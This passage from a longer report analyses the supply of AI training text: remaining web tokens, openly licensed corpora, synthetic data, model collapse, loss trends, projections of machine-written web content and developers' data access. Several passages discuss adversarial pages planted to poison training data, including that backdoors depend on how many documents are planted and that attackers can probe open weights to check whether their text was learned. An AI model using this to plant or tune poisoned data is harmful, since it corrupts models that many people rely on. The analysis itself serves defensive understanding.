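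The 300 trillion tokens count some text more than once. The team's 2022 estimate was about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. They raised it fivefold after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections of books and papers. They raised it another two to five times because a model can train on the same text several times without much loss. Dividing 300 trillion by two to five leaves 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text.

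When the stock of text runs out depends on how developers train. Many "overtrain", giving a small model far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. In the Epoch AI projections, overtraining by a factor of 5 uses up the stock by 2027, and by a factor of 100, by 2025. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. If both are right, some developers have already reached the limit, but outsiders can't confirm this because the leading companies don't publish the size of their corpora.

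Openly licensed text is a tiny part of this stock. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) compares its corpus with three others and gives their sizes in terabytes. The token counts below assume six bytes per English word, including the space, and 0.8 words per token.

| Corpus | Size | Rough number of tokens | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Pile | 7.6 TB | 1.6 trillion | 30 sources, mostly English |
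| Common Corpus | 7.4 TB | 1.5 trillion | Similar licences, more languages |
| KL3M | 3 TB | 0.6 trillion | Almost entirely government documents |
| Open License Corpus | 0.85 TB | 0.2 trillion | 12 sources |

The largest of them is about half a percent of the 300 trillion. The conversion is crude, especially for code and for languages other than English, but even if it is off by a factor of two, the share would be no more than about one percent.

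Buying newspaper archives wouldn't supply enough text to replace the open web. At the 95 million tokens a year assumed earlier for licensed news, a paper with a 150-year archive has about 14 billion tokens (95 million × 150). A developer would need more than 400 such archives to match the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The real number is probably higher, since the older issues exist only as scans, and software that reads scans makes mistakes.

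### Models trained on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile to find out whether open text is enough to train a good model. They included only works in the public domain and works whose licences let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. The corpus includes research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, code, wikis and transcripts of over 1.1 million YouTube videos. They left out text generated by language models because nobody has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce openly licensed output.

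The researchers first compared corpora by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on the three other open corpora on every benchmark. The model trained on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, scored highest on most benchmarks. The Common Pile model scored highest on MMLU and ARC, which test academic and scientific knowledge, but did significantly worse on three tests of everyday common sense.

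Kandpal and colleagues suggest this is because performance on one of those tests, HellaSwag, depends heavily on tutorials, personal blogs, and text about hobbies and sports, and the Common Pile has little of these. The gardener's guide to pruning apple trees is typical of what's missing. Few people who write such pages think to add an open licence.

The team then trained two larger 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens and beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks, by a wide margin on code. The second was trained on 2 trillion tokens and was competitive with Meta's Llama 2 and other models.

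These comparisons are more favorable to open text than the FineWeb test was, because the rival models date from 2023 and 2024 and developers have since become much better at filtering web data. A fair test at 7 billion parameters would require training a second model of the same design on current web data. The team did this only at the smaller scale.

The researchers also ran short of open text. They planned up to six passes over some sources for the first Comma model. For the second, they repeated the whole mixture about twice, so it was trained on some sources up to 16 times. They included Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which had been trained on 36 trillion tokens, as an upper bound, and it did better on most benchmarks. The gap reflects both less text and different text, and nobody can separate the two effects without an open corpus twenty times larger.

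A newer and smaller model shows the same pattern. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on Common Pile text. It did best among the openly trained models of its size but trailed Comma and models whose training data may include copyrighted text. Its makers needed it for a method of limiting copyright risk and didn't try to build the best small model possible.

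Stricter readings of the licences would shrink the supply further. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a collection centred on Dutch, excludes text under "share-alike" terms because a model trained on it might have to carry the same terms. Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange both use such a licence. KL3M applies the same exclusion, so it consists almost entirely of government documents.

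Open licences do little to protect against planted text. The Common Pile includes text from Stack Exchange and wikis, where anyone can post or edit, as well as comments from the code-sharing site GitHub and pages from 52 Common Crawl snapshots. The web pages are probably safer than average because the team checked the thousand largest domains by hand, though it was checking their licences rather than looking for planted text.

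### Using every page whose owner hasn't objected

Apertus, a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, takes a looser approach. Its developers trained both models on 15 trillion tokens, two and a half times as many as in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. *Apertus* (2025) calls this text permissively licensed, but for web pages that mostly means the site hadn't blocked the popular AI crawlers by January 2025. Leaving crawlers unblocked doesn't grant a license, and some site owners may not know they can use robots.txt to block them.

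The developers also applied the January 2025 rules to older crawls, so if a newspaper began blocking crawlers in 2024, they removed even its articles from 2015. This respects owners' wishes better than the usual practice of following only the rules in force when the crawler visited. But reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, so this approach removes more of the reputable reporting, including old articles that other developers would still have.

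In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without pages from sites that had opted out of crawling. Excluding those pages barely reduced general knowledge, but models trained without the major publishers did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine. Averages like these don't measure whether a model is less accurate about last year's news or more likely to repeat propaganda about it as fact.

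### Rewriting the web and generating text afresh

Synthetic data seems to solve the scarcity of training text, since a developer can generate as much of it as the computing budget allows. A model can either rewrite an existing page, for example as questions and answers, or write a new text, such as a textbook chapter, from a short prompt.

Published training recipes use a lot of synthetic and rewritten text. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a web corpus from the chip company Nvidia in which 1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion tokens, or 30%, are synthetic, much of it rewritten from web pages. Microsoft used a larger share in Phi-4, a small model from December 2024. According to its technical report, 40% of the pretraining tokens were synthetic, 15% were rewritten web text, and 15% were unmodified web pages.

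Rewriting helps most when good text is scarce. In tests for its model Kimi K2 (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared training on the same factual text ten times with training on ten different rewrites once each. The model answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly in the first case and 28.9% in the second. The facts were the same, so the gain came from the varied wording.

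In the most systematic comparison, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over a thousand models. Rewritten text on its own was no better than ordinary web text. A mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds web text reached the same loss (prediction error) five to ten times faster than web text alone when the amount of data was large. Newly generated textbook-style text did worse on its own, particularly with little data. Generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better training text.

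The best mixtures in that study were still mostly web text, and their synthetic third was made by rewriting web text too. A rewrite can carry over a planted claim from the original. Synthetic data can help a developer get more out of a trusted collection, but it won't supply facts missing from both the collection and the generator.

Patel and Han leave open whether synthetic data can extend a corpus indefinitely without harm, but they point to a limit on keeping only the very best pages. A developer who filters that strictly has to repeat the remaining pages dozens of times, and they cite 2026 experiments in which a larger corpus of lower average quality gave better results.

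### Model collapse

Researchers worry about model collapse, in which models deteriorate as they learn from the output of earlier models. Its simplest cause is sampling.

Suppose that two of 1,000 gardening articles advise readers to prune apricots in summer. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new articles, each with a 0.2% chance of containing the advice. The chance that none of them does is

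0.998^1000 ≈ 13.5%.

If none of the new articles contain the advice, a second model trained only on them can't learn it. If one article has it, the second model sees it in only one of 1,000 articles, and the advice is more likely to be lost in the next round. Under these assumptions, the advice has disappeared in about 54% of cases after five generations and 71% after ten. Advice that appears in 600 articles is in no danger of disappearing over the same period. Real models also fit their data imperfectly, so other errors accumulate in addition to the loss of rare information.

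*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows how language models degrade when model output replaces their training text. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, fine-tuned the next model on the replacement, and repeated the cycle. Perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28. In one example, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in every round, the damage was minor.

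Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody throws away the old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. In linear regression, a simple model that they could solve exactly, if the first generation's error is E, then after n generations

error with replacement = E × n,

error with accumulation ≤ E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

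When each generation's data is added to the training pool instead of replacing earlier data, the squared error never exceeds 1.65 times its starting level, however many generations follow. The batch added in generation n is 1/n of the pool, and its effect on the squared error is proportional to 1/n². After ten generations, the error is ten times as large with replacement and at most 1.55 times as large with accumulation. Small language models trained on children's stories followed the same pattern.

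The web lies somewhere between replacement and accumulation. If new or rewritten pages replace two-fifths of the English pages in Common Crawl each year, as the estimates of machine-written text seem to imply, a developer who uses only the latest crawl is fairly close to replacement, while one who pools a hundred crawls is accumulating. Training on the whole pool also gets more expensive with each generation, because the pool keeps growing.

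*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is more pessimistic. It found that in regression models, even 1% synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from improving performance. The intuition is that if 1% of the data comes from a source that is off by one unit, the average shifts by 0.01, however much data is added in the same proportions. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who showed only that the error stays bounded, because a bounded error can still be too large for a developer spending heavily to reduce it.

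Kang and colleagues found no deterioration from training on rewritten text at the scales they consider foreseeable, but mixtures with generated textbook-style text did show patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts. The reason may be that a rewrite stays tied to a page somebody wrote, while a generated textbook contains only what the model is likely to produce. Machine-written web pages include both kinds of text, and their owners discard or edit some of the drafts, so experiments that train on unselected output probably overstate the danger of collapse.

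Collapse and poisoning need different remedies. Training on machine-written text could cause collapse even if none of the text was meant to deceive. Collapse erodes rare knowledge first and shows up in average measures such as perplexity. Keeping the old human text largely prevents it, even if a few of the old web pages contain planted claims. Poisoning is deliberate, can leave every average measure unchanged, and persists when a developer adds clean text.

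### What a date, an expert or a program can verify

Text from before 2022 is the easiest to verify in bulk, because a crawl records when it saved each page. The date printed on a page is weaker evidence, since the owner can rewrite a 2019 article today without changing the date. Old captures contain almost no machine-written text and little that anyone wrote to influence a chatbot, but they do contain ordinary spam and propaganda, and they don't cover later events. The Common Pile includes much older text, such as American patents from 1782 onward and British parliamentary debates since 1918.

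Textbooks and medical papers have authors who are accountable for them and often editors who have checked them, although an expert can still be wrong or paid to take a position. New expert writing is too expensive to replace the web. At $200 for a 1,000-word article, the price used earlier for content farms, a trillion tokens would cost $160 billion. It can make sense for developers to commission expert writing for post-training, where they need far less text.

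In mathematics and code, programs can check what a model writes. A developer has a model write many solutions to a problem, runs each through a proof checker or a set of tests, and trains on those that pass. Computing power is the main limit on how much data this method produces, and a sound proof checker rejects any false proof. Tests are less reliable because they cover only the inputs someone thought of, so a function could pass them all and still do something harmful on another input.

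All three leave out much of what people ask chatbots about, such as whether a restaurant is still open or what happened in a village near a front line. Experts write about some of this months later, but they never write about most of it. The pre-2022 archive has nothing on later events. To cover recent events, a developer has to use the current web, pay a publisher that employs reporters, or rely on retrieval instead of training. Propagandists face the least competition on these subjects.

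### Is a polluted web already holding models back?

If machine-written and hostile pages were already degrading the supply of text, base models (pretrained models before post-training) should be improving more slowly. In November 2026, OpenAI published its pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

The loss here is log-perplexity, the logarithm of the perplexity used in the poisoning experiments. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. If a model gave two actual next tokens probabilities of ½ and ¼, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04, and its perplexity is about 2.8.

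In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from 2% to 14%. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

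The trend in loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that a polluted web has become the main limit on models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which machine-written pages went from rare to common. This flat period could have supported the idea. But GPT-4.5, a larger model from the middle of the period, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5, so a bigger model could evidently still improve on the data of the time. After the flat period, the loss fell faster while the machine-written share of the web kept rising.

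The timing may have a fairly mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the 7.1 mostly measures catching up. The shape of the curve may also be less reliable than it looks, because OpenAI's test set is small and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact.

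*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this curve also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in the first company's curve. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared.

The larger problem for this question is that OpenAI's test set comes from its own codebase and contains no web articles. A model could get much better at predicting code, perhaps because its training mix has more code or more program-checked solutions, while its knowledge of a war in a poorly covered region gets worse. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code, later models might also predict it better for that reason alone. And OpenAI hasn't said how much of its training text comes from the open web. It may have replaced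 web text that was getting worse with text from other sources, which would produce the same curve.

Patel and Han ran a more direct test, though a small one. They took a public model recipe and a public text corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power would have, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. The public web corpora that developers train on therefore became more useful over a period that included the first years of chatbot text.

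That result reflects both the quality of the raw pages and how well they were filtered. The 2019 corpus held only about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the later ones drew on far more of the web and used much better classifiers. The raw pages could have got worse while better filtering more than made up for it. Patel and Han also warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to store bad text alongside good.

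A modest experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers could apply the same filters to a 2021 crawl and a 2026 crawl, train identical models on equal amounts of text from each, and test both models on new human-written articles about lasting subjects such as cooking and medicine. A worse score for the 2026 model would be evidence of pollution.

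## What the trends imply for the web of 2030

The open web's usefulness to developers in 2030 will depend partly on how much of it language models have written by then, and on how much of that text is meant to manipulate other models. Forecasts of the machine-written share go back to at least 2020, and the best-known one was far too high.

### Where the 90% forecast came from

Europol, the EU's police agency, wrote in its 2022 report on deepfakes, *Facing reality?*, that as much as 90% of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". It attributed the estimate to "experts", but its footnote cites only a 2020 book by Nina Schick.

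Reason's *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic* traces the number to a single interview in that book. Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, which makes and sells AI-generated video, told Schick that synthetic video might account for up to 90% of all video within three to five years. Europol attributed the figure to "experts" and applied it to all online content. The New York Times later repeated Europol's version.

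The forecast was far too high for text. In the 2026 samples, an estimated 10% to 24% of pages online and about half of new English articles were machine-written. The original claim about video is harder to judge, because those samples don't cover video and because "as much as 90%" is compatible with any lower number.

*WHAT IF 99% OF THE METAVERSE IS MADE BY AI?* (Hvitved, 2022) reports an even bolder prediction from a colleague at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, who expected 99% to 99.9% of the internet to be AI-generated by 2025 to 2030 in a scenario where the language model GPT-3 "gets loose". Hvitved called forecasting a particular percentage futile, and that view has held up better than the colleague's prediction.

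### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts are vaguer. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicts that half of organisations will adopt "zero-trust" data governance by 2028, meaning they will no longer assume data is reliable or human-made without checking. It also expects that nearly all the sources developers train on will eventually contain AI-generated data, but doesn't say when or how much. Its only supporting figure comes from a survey in which 84% of respondents expected their company to spend more on generative AI in 2026, which is weak evidence about the web.

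GPTZero estimates that 16% of the internet and 11.6% of posts on X are machine-written. The Living Library's *The internet is filling up with AI* reports that GPTZero predicts AI content will, at the current rate, "dominate every major platform within a decade". If "dominate" means more than half, the share on X would have to rise by about four percentage points a year. That is possible, but GPTZero has an interest in the prediction because it sells an AI detector.

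Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, borrows a model from the study of infectious disease. Models "infect" text collections with synthetic text, and the collections infect the next models. Whether the infection persists depends on

R₀ = √[β_D × β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D) × (γ_M + μ_M))],

where the β terms are the monthly infection rates of data (D) and models (M), the γ terms are the rates at which people clean or retrain them, and the μ terms are the rates at which they go out of use. Wang's baseline values give √[0.216 × 0.340 / (0.119 × 0.090)] ≈ 2.6. Anything above 1 means that contamination settles at a lasting level instead of dying out.

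The formula is standard, but the inputs are weak. Wang derives the infection rate for data from six estimates of how common AI text was between 2023 and 2025, and one of these, 74% of newly indexed pages, is a projection. The cleaning rate is based on the assumption that about 12% of platforms use detectors. Wang calls the calibration illustrative, and it can't support a numerical forecast for 2030.

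### Projecting the machine-written share

The projections below are original arithmetic, not a published forecast. They start from the estimate by Visokay and colleagues that 23.6% of qualifying pages in August 2026 contained machine-written text, and they run for 4.4 years, to the end of 2030. If the share keeps growing by 8.1 points a year, it reaches

23.6 + 8.1 × 4.4 ≈ 59%.

A straight-line projection doesn't account for the limit that AI text's share of all pages can't rise above its share of new pages. The projection crosses 50% in late 2029, which would require the share of new pages to rise well above the level where Graphite found it had stalled.

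The alternative is to let growth slow as the stock S approaches a fixed flow share f:

growth per year = k × (f − S).

The current growth rate and the current gap give k. For f = 50%, k = 8.1 / (50 − 23.6) ≈ 0.31. After t years, the stock is

S(t) = f − (f − 23.6) × e^(−kt),

which gives 50 − 26.4 × e^(−0.31 × 4.4) ≈ 43%. For f = 35%, the gap is only 11.4 points, so k ≈ 0.71 and the result is 35 − 11.4 × e^(−0.71 × 4.4) ≈ 35%.

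Neither value of f quite matches the stock it is applied to, because both values come from differently defined samples of English text, while the 23.6% covers pages in all languages. Nobody has measured the flow of new pages in other languages.

The 35% ceiling already looks doubtful for English. Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages at 32.8% in August 2026, after it had grown by 10.8 points a year. If the ceiling is right, that growth should stop almost at once. If the English share passes 35% in the next few crawls, the ceiling is too low.

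The result for f = 50% is fairly stable. Starting from 15% instead of 23.6%, with the same k, lowers it only to 41%. The 8.1 points are an average over 19 months in which the gap was wider, and fitting k to that whole period also gives 41%. About 40% therefore seems a better guess than 59% for pages with a fair amount of text, if the flow has levelled off.

A stricter measure would give a much lower figure. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10% of English pages of any length in July 2026, and the flagged share of .com pages had been growing by about 3.9 points a year. If the share of English pages grew at that rate, it would reach about 27% by the end of 2030.

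Counting typical chatbot habits is a rough check that needs no detector, but the results are mixed. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.3 per 10,000 words in early 2024 to 11.2 in early 2026. Words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", stayed at about 26 per 10,000, possibly because newer models use different words.

The category of AI-written text may mean less by 2030. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* quotes the computer scientist Stefano Soatto, who calls human and AI writing "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy". If most people use a model to edit their drafts, a measure that includes AI-edited text could pass 59% even if no new content farms appear.

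### From machine-written to adversarial

None of these projections is a forecast of adversarial text, since honest businesses use chatbots and propagandists can do without them. The adversarial share is

M × a + (1 − M) × b,

where M is the machine-written share, a is the fraction of machine-written pages that are adversarial, and b is the same fraction for human-written pages.

Nobody has measured a or b, and existing counts, such as the eight pages in a million with explicit commands to AI systems, are far too narrow to use as estimates. The central case assumes that a is 1% and b is 0.1%, since automation makes mass publishing cheap. It also assumes that either could be ten times higher or lower. With these central values and M at 43%, the adversarial share in 2030 is about 0.5%.

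| What varies | Low and high values | Adversarial share in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-written share, M | 35% and 59% | 0.42% to 0.63% |
| Adversarial fraction of human-written pages, b | 0.01% and 1% | 0.44% to 1.0% |
| Adversarial fraction of machine-written pages, a | 0.1% and 10% | 0.10% to 4.4% |
| All three | All low, then all high | 0.04% to 6.3% |

The result depends mostly on a, so even a perfect forecast of machine-written text would leave most of the uncertainty. If a and b stay constant, the growth in machine writing raises the adversarial share by just over half between 2026 and 2030. If a also triples, perhaps because content farms funded by advertising close while sellers and propagandists keep publishing, the share more than quadruples.

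A crawl the size of August 2026's would have roughly 1.2 billion pages with enough text, so even 0.04% would be about 500,000 pages. The success of a backdoor can depend more on the number of planted documents than on their share. But those 500,000 pages would serve thousands of different aims, and most of their owners would want a recommendation rather than a backdoor.

A small study could remove some of this uncertainty. Reviewers who read 2,000 random machine-written pages should find about 20 adversarial ones if the adversarial share, a, is 1%, and about 200 if it is 10%. They would disagree about many of the promotional pages, but probably not enough to confuse 1% with 10%.

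### What happened to email spam

Email has already been through a flood of unwanted text and partly recovered. Spam peaked at 85.2% of email traffic in 2009, according to a press release in SCCyberworld's *Spam in 2011* (2012). The security company Kaspersky recorded 82.2% in 2010, 80.3% in 2011 and 72.1% in 2012, and Kaspersky (2026) put the share at 45.0% in 2025. Spam therefore fell from almost six messages per genuine one to less than one.

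Most people saw little email spam even near its peak. Quarterman (2010), in *Economic Incentives for Cooperation to Fight Spam*, put spam at around 90% of email but noted that Gmail and Yahoo users might not notice, because those services filtered it well. An AI developer's filters could likewise keep a training corpus much cleaner than the web it is drawn from.

Bill Gates predicted that spam filtering would "not be the magic solution" (Motherboard, *Spam Is Dead, Long Live Spam*), but filters improved faster than many people expected. Kaspersky's analysts credited filters with much of the decline in spam in 2012, when filters typically caught at least 98% of it, according to *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) on the economics blog Conversable Economist. Many providers had also begun to require digital signatures that verify which domain sent a message.

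Filtering made spam unprofitable. The blog describes a campaign in which a group tried to send 345 million messages. A blacklist stopped three-quarters of them, and the rest led to 28 purchases. At $150 per million messages, Kaspersky's estimate of the average price, the campaign would have cost about $52,000, or more than $1,800 per sale. Legal advertising had meanwhile become cheap. Kaspersky estimated that one click cost at least $4.45 through spam and $0.10 on Facebook.

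Shutting down large operators also helped reduce spam. Global email traffic fell by a third after one big spammer was shut down in 2009, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012). This is mildly encouraging for the web, because fewer than 300 operators ran most of the 15,000 French fake news sites.

The recovery from spam was expensive and incomplete. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost Americans almost $20 billion a year, about a hundred times what spammers and their clients took in worldwide. Kaspersky's *Spam in 2012* warned that senders of fraudulent and malicious spam couldn't move to legal platforms as ordinary advertisers had. Malicious and unwanted attachments were still increasing in 2025, up 15% from the previous year. If AI companies sold cheap, clearly labelled advertisements, they might draw fungicide makers away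 from planting comments, but state propagandists would have no use for labelled advertisements.

Spam filters for email improve through feedback that filters for training data lack. An email provider sees messages as they arrive and hears from users about the spam its filter missed, while a developer collects a training corpus once and gets no reports of the comments planted in it. A missed email also reaches one person, whereas a planted document can help change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it. Retrieval is more like email, because an operator can quickly block a bad site.

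### What happened after Google's Panda update

Content farms existed long before chatbots. In February 2011 Google changed its ranking to push them down, and said the change, later known as Panda, noticeably affected 11.8% of searches. That is a large effect on what people saw, but the figure measures searches rather than pages, so we can't tell from it how many farms closed or how much less they published.

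A lower ranking could also make a page unprofitable more easily then, because people wrote the articles. Suppose a freelancer's article cost $15 and each visit earned one cent. A page that would otherwise get 5,000 visits would lose money if a lower ranking cut them by more than 70%. A machine-written page that costs ten cents would stay profitable until it had lost 99.8% of those visits.

Panda also worked by reducing human traffic to sites, so it is a limited guide to the effects of filtering training data. An article that Google has moved to the tenth page of results is still online, and a crawler can still save it. Content farm owners could see their traffic fall and respond, but publishers rarely learn that an AI developer's filter has dropped a page. Filtering a corpus may therefore protect a model without discouraging people from publishing content aimed at it.

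### Three paths for developers' data

Developers could keep training mainly on a filtered open web, combine it with other sources, or move mainly to licensed and verified text. Even without adversarial content, the limited supply of web text would make it hard to rely on the web for further growth in training data. The training datasets of leading language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. At that rate, a developer who used 36 trillion tokens in 2025, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, would need most of the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens by 2027.

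The filtered web could remain the largest single source of training text. Developers would probably keep using it if appeals courts accepted training on public pages as fair use and no one traced a serious product failure to planted text. Cost is another reason to use it, especially for open projects that can't buy archives. The clearest sign of this outcome by 2028 would be training recipes that still take about three-quarters of their tokens from crawls, as Olmo 3's does, and treat new pages much like old ones. Better filters would also be consistent with this outcome.

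A mixture of data sources looks most likely, because each makes up for a weakness in the others. The web supplies everyday knowledge, licensed feeds supply current news, and programs can check mathematics and code. Epoch AI doesn't expect data as a whole to run out by 2030. It suggests that images, video and audio might expand the public supply tenfold or more, if training on them proves useful enough. Synthetic text could add tens of trillions of tokens a year. In early 2024, OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year, which is as much as Qwen3's whole corpus.

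If developers shift to mixed sources, unmodified web pages should supply less than half of the tokens in their training recipes by 2028. Such pages supplied only 15% of Phi-4's tokens in 2024, but Phi-4 was a small model, so the test is whether large general-purpose models do the same. Another sign would be selection rules that depend on a page's date, such as taking most pages saved before 2022 but only pages from selected sites after that.

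AI developers probably won't move to mainly licensed and verified text without a shock. An appeals court could rule that training on public news articles requires permission, or investigators could show that text planted on the web had put a backdoor in a widely used model. Regulation might also contribute. Gartner expects some regions to tighten requirements for verifying "AI-free" data, though these rules would still allow propaganda written by people.

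Better search tools could move developers in the same direction more gradually. Epoch AI points out that if models become good at looking things up, developers have less need to collect text that a search can find. A developer could then train on a smaller, cleaner corpus and rely on retrieval for details such as restaurant hours and village news. The model's weights would be harder to poison, but its answers would depend more on pages that anyone can change overnight.

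The main obstacle to this path is that openly licensed text makes up at most about 1% of the usable stock. The path would become much more credible if, by 2028, a model trained without crawled pages matched a web-trained model of the same size on everyday common sense, where the Common Pile model fell short. Another sign would be a large developer switching off its training crawler while keeping the one that fetches pages for live answers, which site owners could confirm from their server records.

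More licensing deals would be weak evidence for any one of the three paths, because most recent deals pay for live access, which is consistent with all three. Contract terms meant to keep out planted text would be more informative.

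## Which developers can still train trustworthy models

Large companies can buy more text and crawl more of the web than universities can. That doesn't automatically make their models trustworthy in the sense used here, because a company could train on clean data and have no way to prove it.

The table compares five overlapping groups of developers. Google, for instance, is a frontier laboratory that also owns a search engine. Most entries are inferences from what these developers own or have published, because nobody seems to have compared the groups' training data directly.

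| Group | Text it can reach | Checks it can afford | What an attacker can learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier laboratories | Own crawls, licensed text, users' chats | Nearly any check that exists | Little before a model's release |
| Owners of platforms and search engines | The same, plus users' posts and pages closed to other crawlers | The same, plus checks on account records | Little, but anyone can post on the platform |
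| Makers of open-weight models | Public archives, own crawls, some licensed text | Anything from very little to nearly everything | Whether a planted text worked, by testing the weights |
| Universities and non-profits | Public archives, openly licensed text | Automatic filters and small samples read by people | Often the whole corpus and every filter |
| Developers in languages with little text | Few web pages, sometimes a national archive | Few tools that work well in the language | How few pages would dominate a topic |

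Developers that own a platform have data that others can't easily buy. People who upload videos to YouTube must let Google use their data for purposes that include AI training, according to Law Society Gazette's *EU to probe Google’s use of content for AI*. Strangers can still plant adversarial text in captions and comments, but the platform's owner can check an account's age and its other activity on the site, while an outside crawler collects only the text.

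Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its maker usually keeps the training data secret. DFRLab writes that makers of open-weight models and smaller developers are less likely to filter their data rigorously. DFRLab didn't measure this, and the claim probably isn't true of the largest open-weight developers, such as Alibaba and Meta. Attackers can test open weights as often as they like to see whether the model learned a text they planted. Auditors can too, and DFRLab could run its own recitation test only because Meta had released a base model.

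Developers who work in languages with little text are probably the most exposed to planted claims, as Graf and colleagues also warn. Suppose that 20,000 English pages and 200 Estonian pages discuss a border incident, and a propaganda network publishes 100 articles about it in each language. Those articles would make up 0.5% of the English pages and a third of the Estonian ones. But a small language has few publishers, so a developer might be able to license text from most of them.

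### Is good data too expensive?

News Corp's deal with OpenAI averages about $50 million a year. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) reports that the magazine publisher People Inc. receives at least $16 million a year from OpenAI. Thomson Reuters reported $33 million in AI licensing revenue.

These are small sums for the buyers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, and the company's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025. The News Corp deal costs 0.4% of that revenue. Price counts about 35 publishers with OpenAI agreements, which is higher than some other counts. If OpenAI paid all 35 as much as News Corp, the total would be $1.75 billion a year, or 13% of revenue. At People Inc.'s rate it would be $560 million, or 4%, and the true figure is probably lower still because most publishers are smaller.

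A non-profit could not afford the same prices. Amazon reportedly pays about $20 million a year to license The New York Times, which is seven times the cost of the entire development of Olmo 3.

The price of data is a barrier for small developers but hardly matters to the largest. A developer who can't pay mainly loses access to current reporting. It isn't clear that they also lose much protection against planted text, since the published descriptions of deals mention no security terms. Legal risk may favour large companies more than licence fees do, because few developers could survive a $1.5 billion settlement like Anthropic's.

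### What Google's crawler can reach

Google uses one crawler, Googlebot, for both its search engine and some of its AI products. In *Google's AI advantage*, published by Cloudflare, Palmieri and Hufnagel compared crawlers on Cloudflare's network. Over two months, Googlebot fetched 1.70 times as many different pages as Anthropic's crawler, 1.76 times as many as OpenAI's, 3.26 times as many as Bing's and 714 times as many as Common Crawl's. It still reached only about 8% of the addresses in the sample.

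The obvious reason for the lead is that sites disappear from Google's search results if they block Googlebot. Among Cloudflare's customers, nearly seven times as many blocked other popular AI crawlers as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot. Publishers also get few visitors in return from the other crawlers. Price reports that OpenAI's crawlers fetched about 1,700 pages for every visitor they sent to a publisher, and Anthropic's fetched about 73,000.

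Google's lead is well supported, but the size of that lead is uncertain. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers and wants regulators to split Googlebot up, so it has an interest in these numbers. The numbers have also changed a lot. In December 2025, Cloudflare's chief executive said Google saw 3.2 times as many pages as OpenAI and 4.8 times as many as Anthropic, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare*. The article with the lower ratios appeared less than two months later.

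A wider crawl could also contain a smaller share of misinformation. In the earlier example of 1,000 news sites, blocking doubled misinformation's share of the open sites, but that share would not rise for a crawler that no site blocked. This is inferred from blocking rates, and nobody outside Google can check it against the company's training data.

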